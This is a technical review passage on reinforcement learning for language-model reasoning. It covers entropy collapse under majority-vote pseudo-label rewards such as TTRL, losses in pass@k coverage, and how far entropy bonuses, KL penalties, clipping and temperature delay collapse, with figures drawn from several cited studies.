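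Those two percentages are close because $e^H$ is almost a straight line when entropy is low. With a starting entropy of 0.3 nats, for example, the formula gives 76% of the gain when 73% of the entropy is lost. So the fit mostly shows that scores rise roughly in proportion to the fall in entropy. That could happen without either causing the other, since both change quickly at first and then level off. *Decomposing the Entropy-Performance Exchange* (2025) describes the same two phases in a Qwen2.5-7B run. In the later phase, an update changed the probability of over 99% of tokens by less than 0.06.

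A better way to test whether a model must lose entropy to become more accurate is to keep its entropy from falling. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the DAPO problems with an answer key and added an entropy bonus whenever entropy dropped below its starting value of about 0.37 nats. Accuracy kept rising. The model finished with an average of 45.4% on five mathematics tests, about the same as the 45.0% from an ordinary run whose entropy fell to 0.018 nats. The relation between entropy and accuracy also varied across tests. The rank correlation between entropy and average accuracy was −0.89 on LiveCodeBench, as the curve would suggest, but +0.42 on AIME 2024 and close to zero on AIME 2025.

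Cui and colleagues' remedy, which restrains updates on tokens with high covariance, also departs from the curve. verl's *Recipe* (2025), a guide to running the method in the verl training library, reports that one version kept entropy more than ten times as high as the baseline's and raised a 7B model's average score from 38.6% to 40.6%. The curve therefore describes the trade-off between entropy and performance only when training does not regulate entropy.

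A model can also do well with hardly any entropy left. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026), a method called GTPO brought training entropy close to zero early on, yet its 7B model scored 71.0% on MATH500 at the end. However, correct rewards make confidence less informative. Jin and colleagues found that training raised the average token probability of both correct and incorrect responses and narrowed the gap between them. The effect was stronger when entropy collapsed more.

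### Rewarded and penalized tokens

Jin and colleagues then asked which tokens cause the fall. In GRPO, every token of a rollout gets the rollout's advantage, so with an answer key, tokens in correct rollouts have positive advantages and tokens in wrong rollouts negative ones. A model they trained without the negative advantages ended with an entropy of 0.015 nats, while one trained without the positive advantages ended with 0.88 nats. They conclude that tokens with positive advantages are the main cause of entropy collapse, and report that their findings also hold for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

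Their explanation is that a positive advantage raises the sampled token and lowers all the others, and the sampled token is usually one the model already favours. This leaves something out. Averaged over all possible samples, rare tokens gain as much from the few times they appear as they lose from the many times they don't. For a single prompt with a 0-or-1 reward $r$,

$$\mathbb E[r\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)] = -\,\mathbb E[(1-r)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)],$$

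because the two expectations without the minus sign add up to zero. Rewarding correct rollouts and penalizing wrong ones therefore move the policy in the same average direction. The large difference in the experiment must come from something this average omits, such as the small number of rollouts or repeated updates on one batch. Repeated updates probably matter, since in ordinary GRPO runs the final entropy was 0.118 nats with one update per batch, 0.023 with two and 0.018 with four.

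*Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives nearly the opposite explanation. It reports that true rewards lower entropy while random rewards do not by themselves, and attributes the difference to the suppression of incorrect reasoning. The run that only penalized tokens is evidence against this explanation, because it used only suppression and ended with far more entropy than the model started with.

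A consensus reward always gives positive advantages to the largest group of rollouts that share an answer. An answer key may instead give them to only two rollouts out of 32, containing steps the model rarely takes, and reinforcing those steps can add variety. The result of Jin and colleagues is therefore a reason to expect token entropy to fall faster under majority voting, though they did not train with that reward.

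### Majority voting and an answer key side by side

He et al. compared the two directly by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO-17k twice, once with a majority reward and once with a reward based on the known answers. They measured average accuracy over 32 solutions per problem on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023. Early in training, the majority-reward run scored as well as the known-answer run on all three tests, and sometimes better. Token entropy fell faster with the majority reward. Later, the majority reward kept rising while reward accuracy and test scores fell.

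The answer-level formula suggests two reasons why entropy falls faster with a majority reward. A majority reward never raises answer entropy on average, whereas a ground-truth reward raises it on prompts where the correct answer is still unlikely. The majority reward also affects more prompts. If a model solves a problem in 5% of its attempts, a group of eight rollouts contains no correct answer 66% of the time, and the ground-truth reward then produces no gradient. A majority reward on the same eight rollouts still pushes the model towards the most common answer, unless they are unanimous. Neither reason fully accounts for the curves, because He and colleagues measured entropy over tokens, and no experiment has isolated either effect.

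Low entropy alone does not cause the later decline in accuracy. Unlike a ground-truth label, which stays the same throughout training, a pseudo-label depends on the policy it is supposed to correct. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and updates on other prompts lower the probability of the correct one from 0.55 to 0.45. With an answer key, the correct answer's advantage grows from +0.45 to +0.55, so training reinforces it more strongly. If the reward instead comes from a majority vote over many samples, the advantage changes from +0.45 to −0.55, and further updates on that prompt make the correct answer even less likely.

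This is also why the fitted curve cannot describe a whole consensus run. The curve reaches its highest score at zero entropy, but in the majority-vote run, the score rose and then fell as entropy declined.

Training with an answer key can also fail. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, a 7B model trained with one of Cui and colleagues' methods for preserving entropy fell from 60.8% on MATH500 at step 3,600 to 0.2% at step 4,000. Its responses ran to the length limit, and the share with a boxed answer dropped from 95.2% to 1.0%. Nearly all rollouts then failed, so the model could learn almost nothing from each group. Unlike collapse under a majority reward, this kind of failure is visible in the training reward.

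Training set size also affects the two kinds of training differently. Jin and colleagues found that when an answer key determined the rewards, models trained on fewer problems ended with lower entropy, but 616 problems gave about the same performance as 17,000. Majority-vote training was stable only on the smallest sets. In both kinds of training, a model can lose variety on a small set of problems and stay accurate on others.

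### Why some models last longer

The starting model strongly affects how long majority-vote training stays useful. He and colleagues compared eleven models from the Qwen and Llama families:

- Among the small Qwen2.5 models, the mathematics version and the one trained on a stronger model's worked solutions kept their majority reward between 0.3 and 0.6. The plain base model and the instruction-tuned model reached 1.0 by step 180.
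- Every Llama model eventually failed. The base model went first, then the mathematics version, then the one fine-tuned on example responses, and the instruction-tuned model lasted longest.
- Qwen3 models changed more gradually than Qwen2.5 models.

Instruction tuning was thus associated with early collapse in one family and late collapse in the other. A majority reward between 0.3 and 0.6 means that a model's sampled answers still differ on many problems. The Qwen models that lasted longest may have done so because training had not yet sharpened them much.

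Starting entropy does not seem to explain these differences. He and colleagues compared two pairs of models, and in both pairs the base model began with higher token entropy than its fine-tuned relative, yet had lower reward accuracy and collapsed sooner. This is the reverse of what the curve of Cui and colleagues suggests. On that curve, the distance from the starting score to the ceiling is $a(e^{H_0}-1)$, where $H_0$ is the starting entropy, so for equal $a$, a model with more entropy has more room to improve. He and colleagues conclude that entropy is a consequence of sharpening and does not determine how it ends. They suggest that the outcome depends on whether the model's confident answers tend to be correct.

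The comparison shows that starting entropy is a poor predictor across different models, but not what would happen if entropy alone changed. The models in each pair also differ in what they had learned, and the durable Qwen model had been trained on solutions from a much stronger model.

Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, came closer to that test, though with correct rewards. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-3B on example programs for between 1.0 and 5.8 passes, then trained each version further with unit tests as the reward. With more fine-tuning, starting entropy fell from 0.227 to 0.120 nats and single-try accuracy rose from 15.1% to 18.7%, but the best pass@10 during reinforcement learning fell from 0.81 to 0.48. In a separate evaluation with 128 samples per problem, the gap after training was much smaller (0.60 against 0.55).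 On DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, lower starting entropy was not harmful.

They attribute the difference to the number of groups with no correct program. With eight rollouts, more than half of the groups fail completely once the success rate is below 8.3%, and the gradient mostly disappears. The most heavily fine-tuned Qwen model fell below that rate during training, while the DeepSeek models started above 35%. This mechanism doesn't apply to majority voting, which still produces a gradient when all rollouts are wrong, as long as they don't all give the same answer. Low starting entropy may therefore be a warning sign when an answer key determines the reward, but not necessarily when a majority vote does.

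### Collapse as a test of the starting model

He et al. compare models by their Model Collapse Step, the training step at which reward accuracy drops below 1% in a majority-vote run. They propose it as a quick way to choose a model for ordinary training with an answer key. They hypothesize that a model whose confidence tracks correctness will take longer to collapse in majority-vote training and will learn more from correct rewards.

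They compared the collapse step of seven models from the OLMo, Llama and Qwen families with each model's improvement on AIME 2024 after one pass through DAPO-17k with correct rewards. Models that collapsed later improved more, and the collapse step predicted the improvement better than the gap between pass@256 and pass@1 did. To save time, they then used settings that speed up collapse, with a separate update for each prompt. The models collapsed at steps 14, 19, 22, 112, 128, 172 and 195, in roughly the same order as before.

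Three of the seven models fail almost at once, and the other four last over 100 steps. A measure could correlate well with later gains just by separating these two groups, and seven models are too few to show whether it also ranks models within each group.

The claimed saving is also uncertain. He and colleagues calculate that the quick version needs 1.19 billion tokens, compared with 6.66 billion for training all seven models with an answer key, a 5.6-fold reduction. Their calculation assumes 32 prompts per step, but their tuning runs used 64, which would reduce the saving to 2.8-fold. The measure as they define it requires an answer key to compute reward accuracy, although they write that it needs no correct answers. A version without labels would have to detect collapse another way, such as by checking when the majority reward reaches 1.

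### Agreement without accuracy

In one run from their study of pseudo-labels, Wang and colleagues adapted Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to the 30 problems of AIME 2025. Almost all the pseudo-labels were wrong from the start. The average share of rollouts giving the most common answer still rose steadily and approached 1, while test accuracy fell to zero.

The model had little accuracy to lose, since only 0.8% of its attempts were correct before training. The rise in agreement is more informative, because it happened with almost no correct labels. If the majority answer is wrong on all 30 problems, converging on each one separately can bring accuracy to zero, even if the model doesn't give the same stock answer to every question. This also qualifies the finding that small datasets are safe. He and colleagues trained on 32 problems with wrong majorities and found that accuracy improved on *other* tests,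 while Wang and colleagues measured accuracy on the training problems themselves.

In the same study, some models collapsed from much higher starting accuracy. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct began at 43.5% on the mathematics part of MMLU-Pro and collapsed under TTRL. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct fell from 39.5% to 10.9% on the same 1,351 questions.

### How much of the early gain is real?

Part of the early improvement may come from learning how to present an answer. According to He and colleagues, this view comes from *No Free Lunch*, which attributes the later decline to the loss of uncertain transitional words that support reasoning. A comparison by Prabhudesai and colleagues suggests how large this part might be, since a random reward produced about three quarters of majority voting's gain on AIME 2024 but only a fifth of it on MATH500.

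Test contamination is another concern. If a model saw a test's answers during pretraining, it may give a memorized answer often enough for that answer to win the vote, and training then makes the model give it more often without improving its reasoning. Wang and colleagues cite *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) for this risk and *Spurious Rewards* (2025) for gains from rewards that have little to do with correctness. Possible contamination is one reason He and colleagues give for testing several model families.

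Wang and colleagues' results make it unlikely that formatting and contamination explain all of the gains. They used only instruction-tuned models, to limit formatting effects, and reported the final checkpoint instead of the best one. TTRL raised Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct from 40.3% to 57.4% on MATH500 and from 18.5% to 29.9% on AMC, so the gains are not limited to Qwen models. It also raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 6.1% to 17.4% on AIME 2025, a competition held after the model's release. On GPQA-Diamond's science questions, the same two models gained less than three points each.

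Average accuracy can improve even when the gain over majority voting is small. Several of the final AIME scores in the study are 3.3%, 13.3%, 16.7% or 20.0%, which are whole numbers of problems out of 30. A model gets such a score if it is always right or always wrong on each problem, so these models had probably settled on one answer per problem. On MATH500, the adapted Llama model solved about 90% of the problems that its majority vote could solve before training, plus some new ones.

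The fairest baseline for these methods is therefore the untrained model's majority vote. Against that baseline, the 27-point gain that Zuo and colleagues report for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME 2024 shrinks to about three points, or one problem. The trained model still has a practical advantage, since it needs only one attempt and the vote needs many.

He and colleagues argue that the gain is much larger than voting can explain. They report that the same model scored 68.1% on AIME 2024 after TTRL, compared with 50.8% for a vote over 1,024 rollouts of the untrained model. For a smaller version, the figures are 48.9% and 37.3%. If these numbers are right, training on some problems must have improved the answers to others, because convergence to the initial majority could not produce them. However, they conflict with the results of Zuo and colleagues for the same model and competition, both after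 training and for the initial vote. The table may describe a different test, so it is weak evidence about AIME until this is resolved.

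## What happens to the chance that one of many attempts is right?

A consensus reward can raise single-try accuracy and lower pass@k in the same run, because it moves probability to the model's most likely answer on every problem, even when that answer is wrong. Suppose the correct answer to one problem is the most likely, with a probability of 0.5. On a second problem, the correct answer has a probability of 0.3, and the most likely answer is wrong and has a probability of 0.4. If training continues until the model always gives the answer that was most likely at the start, average single-try accuracy rises from 0.4 to 0.5, but pass@2 falls from 0.63 to 0.5 because the model can no longer solve the second problem.

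| | Pass@1 before | Pass@16 before | Pass@1 after | Pass@16 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First problem | 0.50 | 0.99998 | 1 | 1 |
| Second problem | 0.30 | 0.997 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.40 | 0.998 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The trained model does better if it has only one attempt. With two attempts, the untrained model is already ahead, at 0.63 against 0.50.

A large majority vote over the untrained model's rollouts also scores 0.50, since it gets the first problem right and the second wrong. Training has made one rollout as good as that vote. Voting over the trained model's rollouts adds nothing, because they all agree. Training with an answer key would have rewarded the correct answer on the second problem too, and the model could have ended with a score of 1 on both problems.

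The gain in pass@1 and the loss in pass@16 don't have to come at the same time. If the probability of the correct answer has risen to 0.9 on the first problem and fallen to 0.1 on the second, average pass@1 is already 0.50, while pass@16 is still 0.91. If the probabilities then move to 0.99 and 0.01, pass@1 stays at 0.50 but pass@16 falls to 0.57. Someone tracking only average accuracy would see no change during the part of the run when pass@16 falls most.

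### Measured losses

The best measurements of this effect come from *Evolving Language Models without Labels*, in which Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2025) propose EVOL-RL, a method that adds a novelty reward to the majority vote. As a baseline, they trained two Qwen3 base models with plain TTRL on three sets of unlabeled problems: the 30 problems of AIME 2024, MATH-500, and the much larger MATH training set. Each cell below gives pass@1 and pass@16 in percent, from 32 rollouts per problem.

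| Model | Test | Untrained | Trained on AIME 2024 | Trained on MATH-500 | Trained on the MATH training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | AIME 2024 | 10.0 / 32.4 | 16.7 / 16.7 | 10.0 / 28.0 | 12.1 / 23.2 |
| 4B | AIME 2025 | 5.5 / 30.0 | 4.6 / 18.5 | 7.2 / 29.9 | 6.8 / 28.6 |
| 4B | AMC | 39.3 / 75.2 | 43.6 / 65.8 | 47.6 / 72.0 | 42.5 / 75.2 |
| 4B | MATH-500 | 67.4 / 89.6 | 73.8 / 84.5 | 79.3 / 83.2 | 75.4 / 86.9 |
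| 4B | GPQA | 34.4 / 85.6 | 35.1 / 73.5 | 36.2 / 75.9 | 36.5 / 81.4 |
| 8B | AIME 2024 | 12.0 / 39.4 | 20.0 / 20.0 | 17.7 / 40.1 | 16.7 / 37.6 |
| 8B | AIME 2025 | 8.2 / 30.8 | 11.4 / 25.4 | 16.5 / 34.3 | 15.6 / 35.9 |
| 8B | AMC | 38.7 / 77.6 | 49.5 / 69.1 | 51.1 / 79.1 | 53.6 / 74.0 |
| 8B | MATH-500 | 63.6 / 91.5 | 76.8 / 86.2 | 85.7 / 91.9 | 81.1 / 91.1 |
| 8B | GPQA | 34.9 / 88.0 | 38.3 / 74.7 | 43.5 / 84.0 | 38.1 / 77.1 |

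The models trained and tested on AIME 2024 ended like the two-problem example. They scored 16.7% and 20.0%, exactly five and six problems out of 30, and 16 attempts solved no more problems than one did. Not even one rollout solved any of the other problems, since that would have raised pass@16 by about 1.7 points. Before training, the smaller model solved about ten problems in 16 attempts and the larger one about twelve. Each model therefore gained two problems' worth of single-try accuracy but lost five or six problems that it could previously solve in at least one of 16 attempts.

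The same pattern appears in the original TTRL results. Seven of the twelve AIME scores that Zuo and colleagues report after training correspond to a whole number of problems out of 30. They mostly sampled 16 rollouts per problem, so only about one score in 16 would do so by chance.

The loss also occurred on problems outside the training set. After training on AIME 2024, the 4B model's pass@16 on AIME 2025 fell from 30.0% to 18.5%, and its pass@1 fell slightly too.

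Training on MATH problems did less damage, and sometimes none. After training on the MATH training set, the 4B model's pass@16 on AMC was unchanged at 75.2%, and the 8B model's pass@16 on AIME 2025 rose from 30.8% to 35.9%. After training on MATH-500, the 8B model improved its pass@16 on four of the five tests, though two of these gains were below one point. The number of training epochs may explain part of the difference. Zuo and colleagues trained for 80 epochs on AIME 2024 and ten on MATH-500, and Zhou and colleagues largely followed their settings. Model size may also matter, since the 4B model lost pass@16 on all five tests after training on MATH-500. But OctoThinker-8B-Hybrid-Base, a model from another family, also lost pass@16 on all five, even as its pass@1 on MATH-500 rose from 33.8% to 63.8%.

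Pass@16 on GPQA's science questions fell in all six runs, by 4 to 13 points. Zhou and colleagues also trained the 8B model on the MATH training set and tested it on MMLU-Pro, SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions from 285 disciplines) and BBEH (hard reasoning tasks). Pass@1 rose on all three, while pass@4 hardly changed.

| Test | Pass@1, before and after | Pass@4, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 47.3 → 53.4 | 74.5 → 73.9 |
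| SuperGPQA | 26.5 → 29.7 | 54.1 → 53.3 |
| BBEH | 10.4 → 12.1 | 24.0 → 24.1 |

The paper's text reports declines in pass@4 on SuperGPQA and BBEH, but its table shows them on MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA. Both declines are smaller than one point, and four attempts are too few to reveal much about coverage.

The same group also trained the 4B model on the MATH training set with EM-RL's token-entropy reward. Pass@16 rose slightly on three tests and fell by 1.1 points on AIME 2024, compared with a 9.2-point fall under TTRL's majority vote. Zhou and colleagues count the entropy reward among the methods that lower pass@16 on AIME 2024, but 1.1 points is a third of one problem. In these runs, at least, majority voting reduced coverage far more than the entropy reward did. He and colleagues found that majority voting lasted longer than the entropy reward, so which does more harm may depend on how long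 training lasts.

Tracking individual problems through training shows how correct answers disappear, which pass@16 does not. Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) did this in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*. With Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on MATH-500, the correct answer made up 41.1% of samples while the majority answer was still changing often, and 3.3% after the majority answer had settled. The 3.3% must describe problems that ended badly, since the model's overall accuracy after training was 52.1%. Selecting problems by outcome guarantees some decline, but the size of this one is still informative. For a single problem with these shares, pass@16 would fall from almost 1 to 0.42.

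### Coverage under correct rewards

Training with ground-truth rewards can also reduce coverage. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after such training on mathematics, code and visual problems. The trained models did better with few attempts (small $k$), but the starting models overtook them once $k$ reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a test of quantitative problems, the 32B base model led by about nine points at $k = 128$. In one run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily fell.

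Training increased both the number of problems with accuracy near 100% and the number with zero accuracy. On AIME 2024, the base model could also solve nearly all the problems that the trained model could solve. Yue and colleagues conclude that training makes the model find known solutions more reliably and adds no new ones. They examined responses to only two problems to support their further claim that the trained model's reasoning was already probable under the base model.

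A ground-truth reward never favours a wrong answer, so the mechanism of the two-problem example can't explain these losses. They could come from problems the model rarely solves. If it succeeds once in 100 attempts, pass@256 is 92%, but only 8% of groups of eight rollouts, the size Yue and colleagues used in this run, contain a correct answer to reinforce. If updates on other problems then lower the success rate to one in 1,000, pass@256 drops to 23%, while pass@1 falls by less than one percentage point.

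A consensus reward suppresses much more common answers. In the two-problem example, it removes an answer that the model gave in 30% of its attempts. This fits the measurements, in which TTRL's losses are already large at $k = 16$, although the two groups used different models and tests.

Yue and colleagues also tested whether the trained models lost coverage only because their outputs had become less varied. They raised the trained model's sampling temperature, which flattens the next-token distribution, until its output entropy matched the base model's. Pass@k improved a little but stayed below the base model's, so low entropy when sampling accounts for only part of the lost coverage.

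### Ability or lucky guesses?

A model that varies its answers more is more likely to include the right one by luck, which weakens the argument that a high pass@k shows ability. The size of this effect depends on the test. GPQA offers four options per question, so a random guesser has a pass@16 of 99%, while the untrained Qwen models reached only 86% and 88%. Their decline to about 74% after training on AIME 2024 mostly means that they repeated their choices more often, and it is little evidence that they lost scientific knowledge.

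AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so uniform guessing would give a pass@16 of only 1.6%, but models don't guess uniformly. A model that guessed the right number in 1% of its attempts at each problem would have a pass@16 of 15%, and the 4B model lost about that many points on AIME 2024. Much of that loss could therefore come from fewer lucky guesses, since Zhou and colleagues' scores count a lucky answer the same as a soundly reasoned one.

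Yue and colleagues anticipated this objection and read the solutions to the hardest problems each model had solved, those with a success rate below 5%. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound chain of reasoning for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the counts were five of six for the base model, leaving out one ambiguous case, and four of six for the trained model. They also found the same crossing curves in programming, where passing every unit test by accident is close to impossible.

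*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) disputes their conclusion using a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both the answer and the chain of thought are correct. A smaller language model judges each chain several times. The paper compares Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained on correct rewards, and reports that Pass@K and CoT-Pass@K lead to different conclusions about what training did. It also reports, from manual inspection, that the base model often reaches correct answers through flawed reasoning.

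Both sets of observations can be true. Yue and colleagues asked whether a large sample contains at least one sound solution, and it can even if most of its correct answers are accidents. Suppose a model answers a problem correctly in 5% of its attempts, and one in ten of those correct attempts has sound reasoning. Its pass@128 is 99.9% if only the answer must be correct, and 47% if the reasoning must also be sound. Reaching 99.9% on the stricter measure would take about ten times as many attempts. The stricter measure thus shifts the base model's curve to the right, and the point where the curves cross can move beyond any $k$ that is practical to test. Whether we say the base model "can" solve the problem then depends on how many attempts we count.

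The judge sometimes accepts flawed reasoning, and with hundreds of attempts per problem, even a low error rate will let through some answers that are correct by accident. The paper therefore also reports a version that requires all of the judge's verdicts on a chain to be positive.

### When lost coverage matters

Pass@1 is the measure that matters to a user who asks a question once and cannot check the answer. The untrained model's correct answer to the second problem would not have helped this user, because neither a single rollout nor a majority vote would reliably have found it. Yue and colleagues say they use pass@k to find the limits of a model's reasoning, not to measure its practical usefulness.

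Coverage is directly useful when something outside the model can recognize a correct attempt. A programmer with a good test suite can sample 16 programs and keep one that passes, and a mathematician with a proof checker can do the same with formal proofs. In these settings pass@16 is the user's success rate, so in the two-problem example, training would cut that rate from 0.998 to 0.50.

Coverage also matters for later training. If a researcher obtains an answer key after the consensus run, the new reward can reinforce the correct answer only if it appears among the rollouts. A correct answer with a probability of 0.3 appears in 94% of groups of eight rollouts. After full collapse onto a wrong answer, it appears in none, and the model can recover only if training on other problems happens to bring the correct answer back.

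### Can training beat the starting model's own vote?

If the model converges to its initial majority answer on every problem, its accuracy after training equals that of a majority vote over a very large number of the starting model's answers. Zuo and colleagues report that TTRL does much better than this. With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on AMC, the average accuracy of 16 rollouts at the end of training was more than 20 points above the accuracy of a 16-rollout vote at the start. They attribute the gain to highly accurate individual rewards and to labels that improve as the model does.

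Accurate rewards alone can't make a model more accurate than its majority vote. When the majority is wrong, the update on that problem makes the wrong answer more likely and all other answers, including the correct one, less likely. The model must therefore correct some of these majorities through what it learns on other problems. Zuo and colleagues found that a model trained on one test also improved on the others, so some transfer occurs, though better formatting could account for part of it.

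Comparing the trained model with a majority vote over a small number of the original model's rollouts can also show a gain, even when training has not changed which answer is most likely. If the correct answer has a probability of 0.6 and a single wrong answer has 0.4, a vote over 16 rollouts is right 79% of the time. After convergence the model is right every time, an apparent gain of 21 points. If the probabilities are reversed, the model loses 21 points, so the average across questions rises only if narrow correct majorities outnumber narrow wrong ones.

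A margin as large as 20 points is more likely to arise because the starting model often failed to give an answer at all. Zuo and colleagues limited responses to 3,072 tokens. They also trained the same 1.5B model separately on each of the five difficulty levels of MATH-500 and published accuracy and response length for each. On the easiest level, the untrained model got 25.9% right and wrote 2,339 tokens on average. On the third level, it got 36.3% right with shorter responses. The model was probably rambling, since it wrote more and scored lower on the easier problems. After training, its responses to the easiest problems averaged 624 tokens, and 71.2% were correct. If the untrained model's completed responses were also about that long, roughly 70% of its responses to these problems must have reached the limit.

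The AMC figures suggest the same thing. Zuo and colleagues report that the 1.5B model's average accuracy on AMC rose from 28.6% to 48.9%. If this run ended near 48.9%, the initial vote scored below 29%, hardly better than a single rollout. Voting normally helps much more than that when a model's answers are readable. The published reward code counts unreadable answers, so "no answer" could win a vote, though the evaluation code may differ.

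Better-prepared models outperform the vote by only a small margin. Wang and colleagues followed Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned relative of the same model, as it adapted on AMC. It gradually came to solve most of the problems that its initial vote had solved, and occasionally solved others. It never recovered the vote's solution to some problems, which they attribute to repeated reinforcement of wrong majority answers.

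Lin and colleagues likewise found few problems on which a model went from failure to success. On MATH-500, they classified 0.2% of problems as learned for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct (one problem), 0.6% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (three) and 0.4% for Qwen3-4B (two). They classified 53.8%, 13.8% and 0.8% as degraded, respectively.

They describe degraded problems as going from correct to incorrect, but for the Llama model this can't be true of all of them. If 53.8% of the problems had ended at zero, accuracy could not exceed 46.2%, yet they report 52.1% after training, up from 43.9%. Many degraded problems must have lost only part of their accuracy. Their headline ratio of 31 degraded problems to each learned one therefore exaggerates the damage, because it counts any decline in accuracy as degradation but only a complete change from failure to success as learning. Their TTRL run may also have been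 weak, since Wang and colleagues reached 57.4% with the same model and test, and Zuo and colleagues reached 61.6%.

Zhou and colleagues tracked the accuracy of the vote and allowed up to 12,288 tokens per response, which makes truncation a much smaller concern. On all three training sets, the accuracy of TTRL's 16-rollout vote rose above the untrained model's, then stayed flat for the rest of the run once the model agreed with itself. The starting vote's accuracy is therefore not a strict limit, although part of the rise may come from narrow majorities widening.

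## Do entropy bonuses, KL penalties and clipping changes prevent collapse?

Entropy bonuses, KL penalties and clipping changes can delay collapse, sometimes by hundreds of steps, but the published evidence doesn't show that any of them prevents it under a consensus reward. Most were developed for training with an answer key, where the problem is falling token entropy. A consensus reward favors low answer entropy, and most of these remedies affect answer entropy only indirectly.

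| Remedy | Change to training | What it acts on directly |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy bonus | Pays for uncertain next-token distributions | Token entropy |
| KL penalty | Charges for distance from a frozen model | The whole response distribution, including answers |
| Wider upper clipping limit | Lets rare tokens in rewarded rollouts gain more per batch | Token entropy, mostly on the way to the majority answer |
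| Higher sampling temperature | Flattens the distributions that produce the rollouts | Token entropy during sampling |
| KL-Cov | Restrains the tokens that contribute most to the fall in entropy | Token entropy |

None of them tracks the marginal answer entropy, $H(A)$, so none responds specifically when different prompts start to get the same answer.

### The entropy bonus and varied wording

An entropy bonus adds the average token entropy of the rollouts to the objective:

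$$J = \mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T} H_t\Big].$$

Here $H_t$ is the entropy of the next-token distribution at position $t$, $T$ is the length of the response, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the bonus. Zhou and colleagues use $\lambda = 0.003$ in EVOL-RL.

At each position, the derivative of the entropy with respect to the score of token $v$ is $-p(v)(\log p(v) + H)$. The entropy bonus therefore raises the score of every token whose probability is below $e^{-H}$ and lowers the others. If two tokens have probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, the threshold is about 0.72, and the bonus shifts probability from the first to the second. The shift is the same whether the two tokens are "so" and "thus" or the first digits of two different answers.

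A model can earn nearly all of this bonus by varying its wording. In a 1,000-token response, keeping two equally likely final answers instead of one adds 0.69 nats in total, which earns a bonus of about 0.000002. Settling on one of them raises the average majority reward by 0.5. GRPO rescales rewards, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is so large that the policy will almost certainly settle on one answer. Making the wording less predictable by 0.01 nats per token earns 0.00003, about 14 times the bonus for keeping a second answer, without reducing the majority reward. The two terms together are therefore highest when the model varies its text but always gives the same final answer.

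The entropy bonus can still preserve some variety of answers as a side effect. The reasoning has usually determined the final answer by the time the model writes it, but a flatter distribution earlier in the solution may lead the model to try another method or make a different mistake, and so reach a different answer. How often this happens depends on the problem, and the bonus is the same whether or not the answer changes.

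### Clipping, the KL penalty and temperature

GRPO's clipping stops the gradient for a token with a positive advantage once the token's new probability exceeds $1+\epsilon$ times its old one. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, a token with probability 0.01 can rise to 0.012 before the limit applies, while a token at 0.9 can't reach its limit of 1.08. The upper limit therefore mostly holds back rare tokens, and raising the upper $\epsilon$ to 0.28, as Zhou and colleagues do, lets their probabilities rise further.

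Under a plain majority reward, only rollouts with the majority answer have positive advantages, so the wider clipping limit helps unusual steps only when they lead to that answer. It can therefore preserve several ways of reaching the majority answer while the answer entropy falls to zero.

Clipping also does nothing if the trainer makes only one update per batch, because the ratio is then always 1. He and colleagues found this setup the most stable, and a wider clipping limit would not have changed it. Zhou and colleagues make eight updates per batch, so the limit can affect their training.

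The KL penalty is the only remedy in the table that depends directly on how far the answer distribution has moved from the starting model's. If the majority answer starts with 50% probability, keeping 10% for the other answers would take a coefficient about 90 times the 0.005 that He and colleagues tested. A penalty that strong would also restrain everything useful the model might learn. Zhou and colleagues' TTRL baseline used a coefficient of 0.001 and still ended with identical pass@1 and pass@16 on the AIME 2024 problems it trained on.

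Sampling at temperature $\tau$ divides every token score by $\tau$. Raising it from 1 to 1.2 changes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.86 and 0.14. The rollouts vary more, so fewer votes are unanimous and sharpening starts more slowly. But the model can cancel the change by multiplying all its scores by 1.2, and the consensus reward reinforces this. A higher temperature can therefore slow collapse but does not change the end state.

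ETTRL, a 2025 variant of TTRL, also changes the sampling. He et al. describe it as a more efficient method that uses entropy to guide a tree search, and they list its reward as the same majority vote. A tree search saves tokens because several rollouts share an opening before they branch. This also makes their votes less independent, since a mistake in the opening affects every branch. Better sampling may improve the pseudo-labels early on, but the reward is still highest when all branches agree.

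### Tuning the training settings

He and colleagues varied four settings, one at a time, while training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO-17k. The defaults were a temperature of 1.0, 64 prompts per batch with a single update, eight rollouts per prompt and no KL penalty. These are the results for majority voting:

| Setting | Value | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0.6 or 0.8 | Pseudo-label accuracy soon becomes unstable |
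| | 1.0 | Steady early gains, later decline |
| | 1.2 | Stable for longer, but a lower peak |
| Prompts per update | 1 | Collapse within 20 steps |
| | 16 to 32 | Gradually more stable |
| | 64 | Most stable |
| KL coefficient | 0.005 | Collapse about 40 steps later, with more variance |
| Rollouts per prompt | 32 | Collapse within 180 steps |
| | 16 | Collapse within 220 steps |
| | 8 or fewer | Stable for one pass, about 270 steps |

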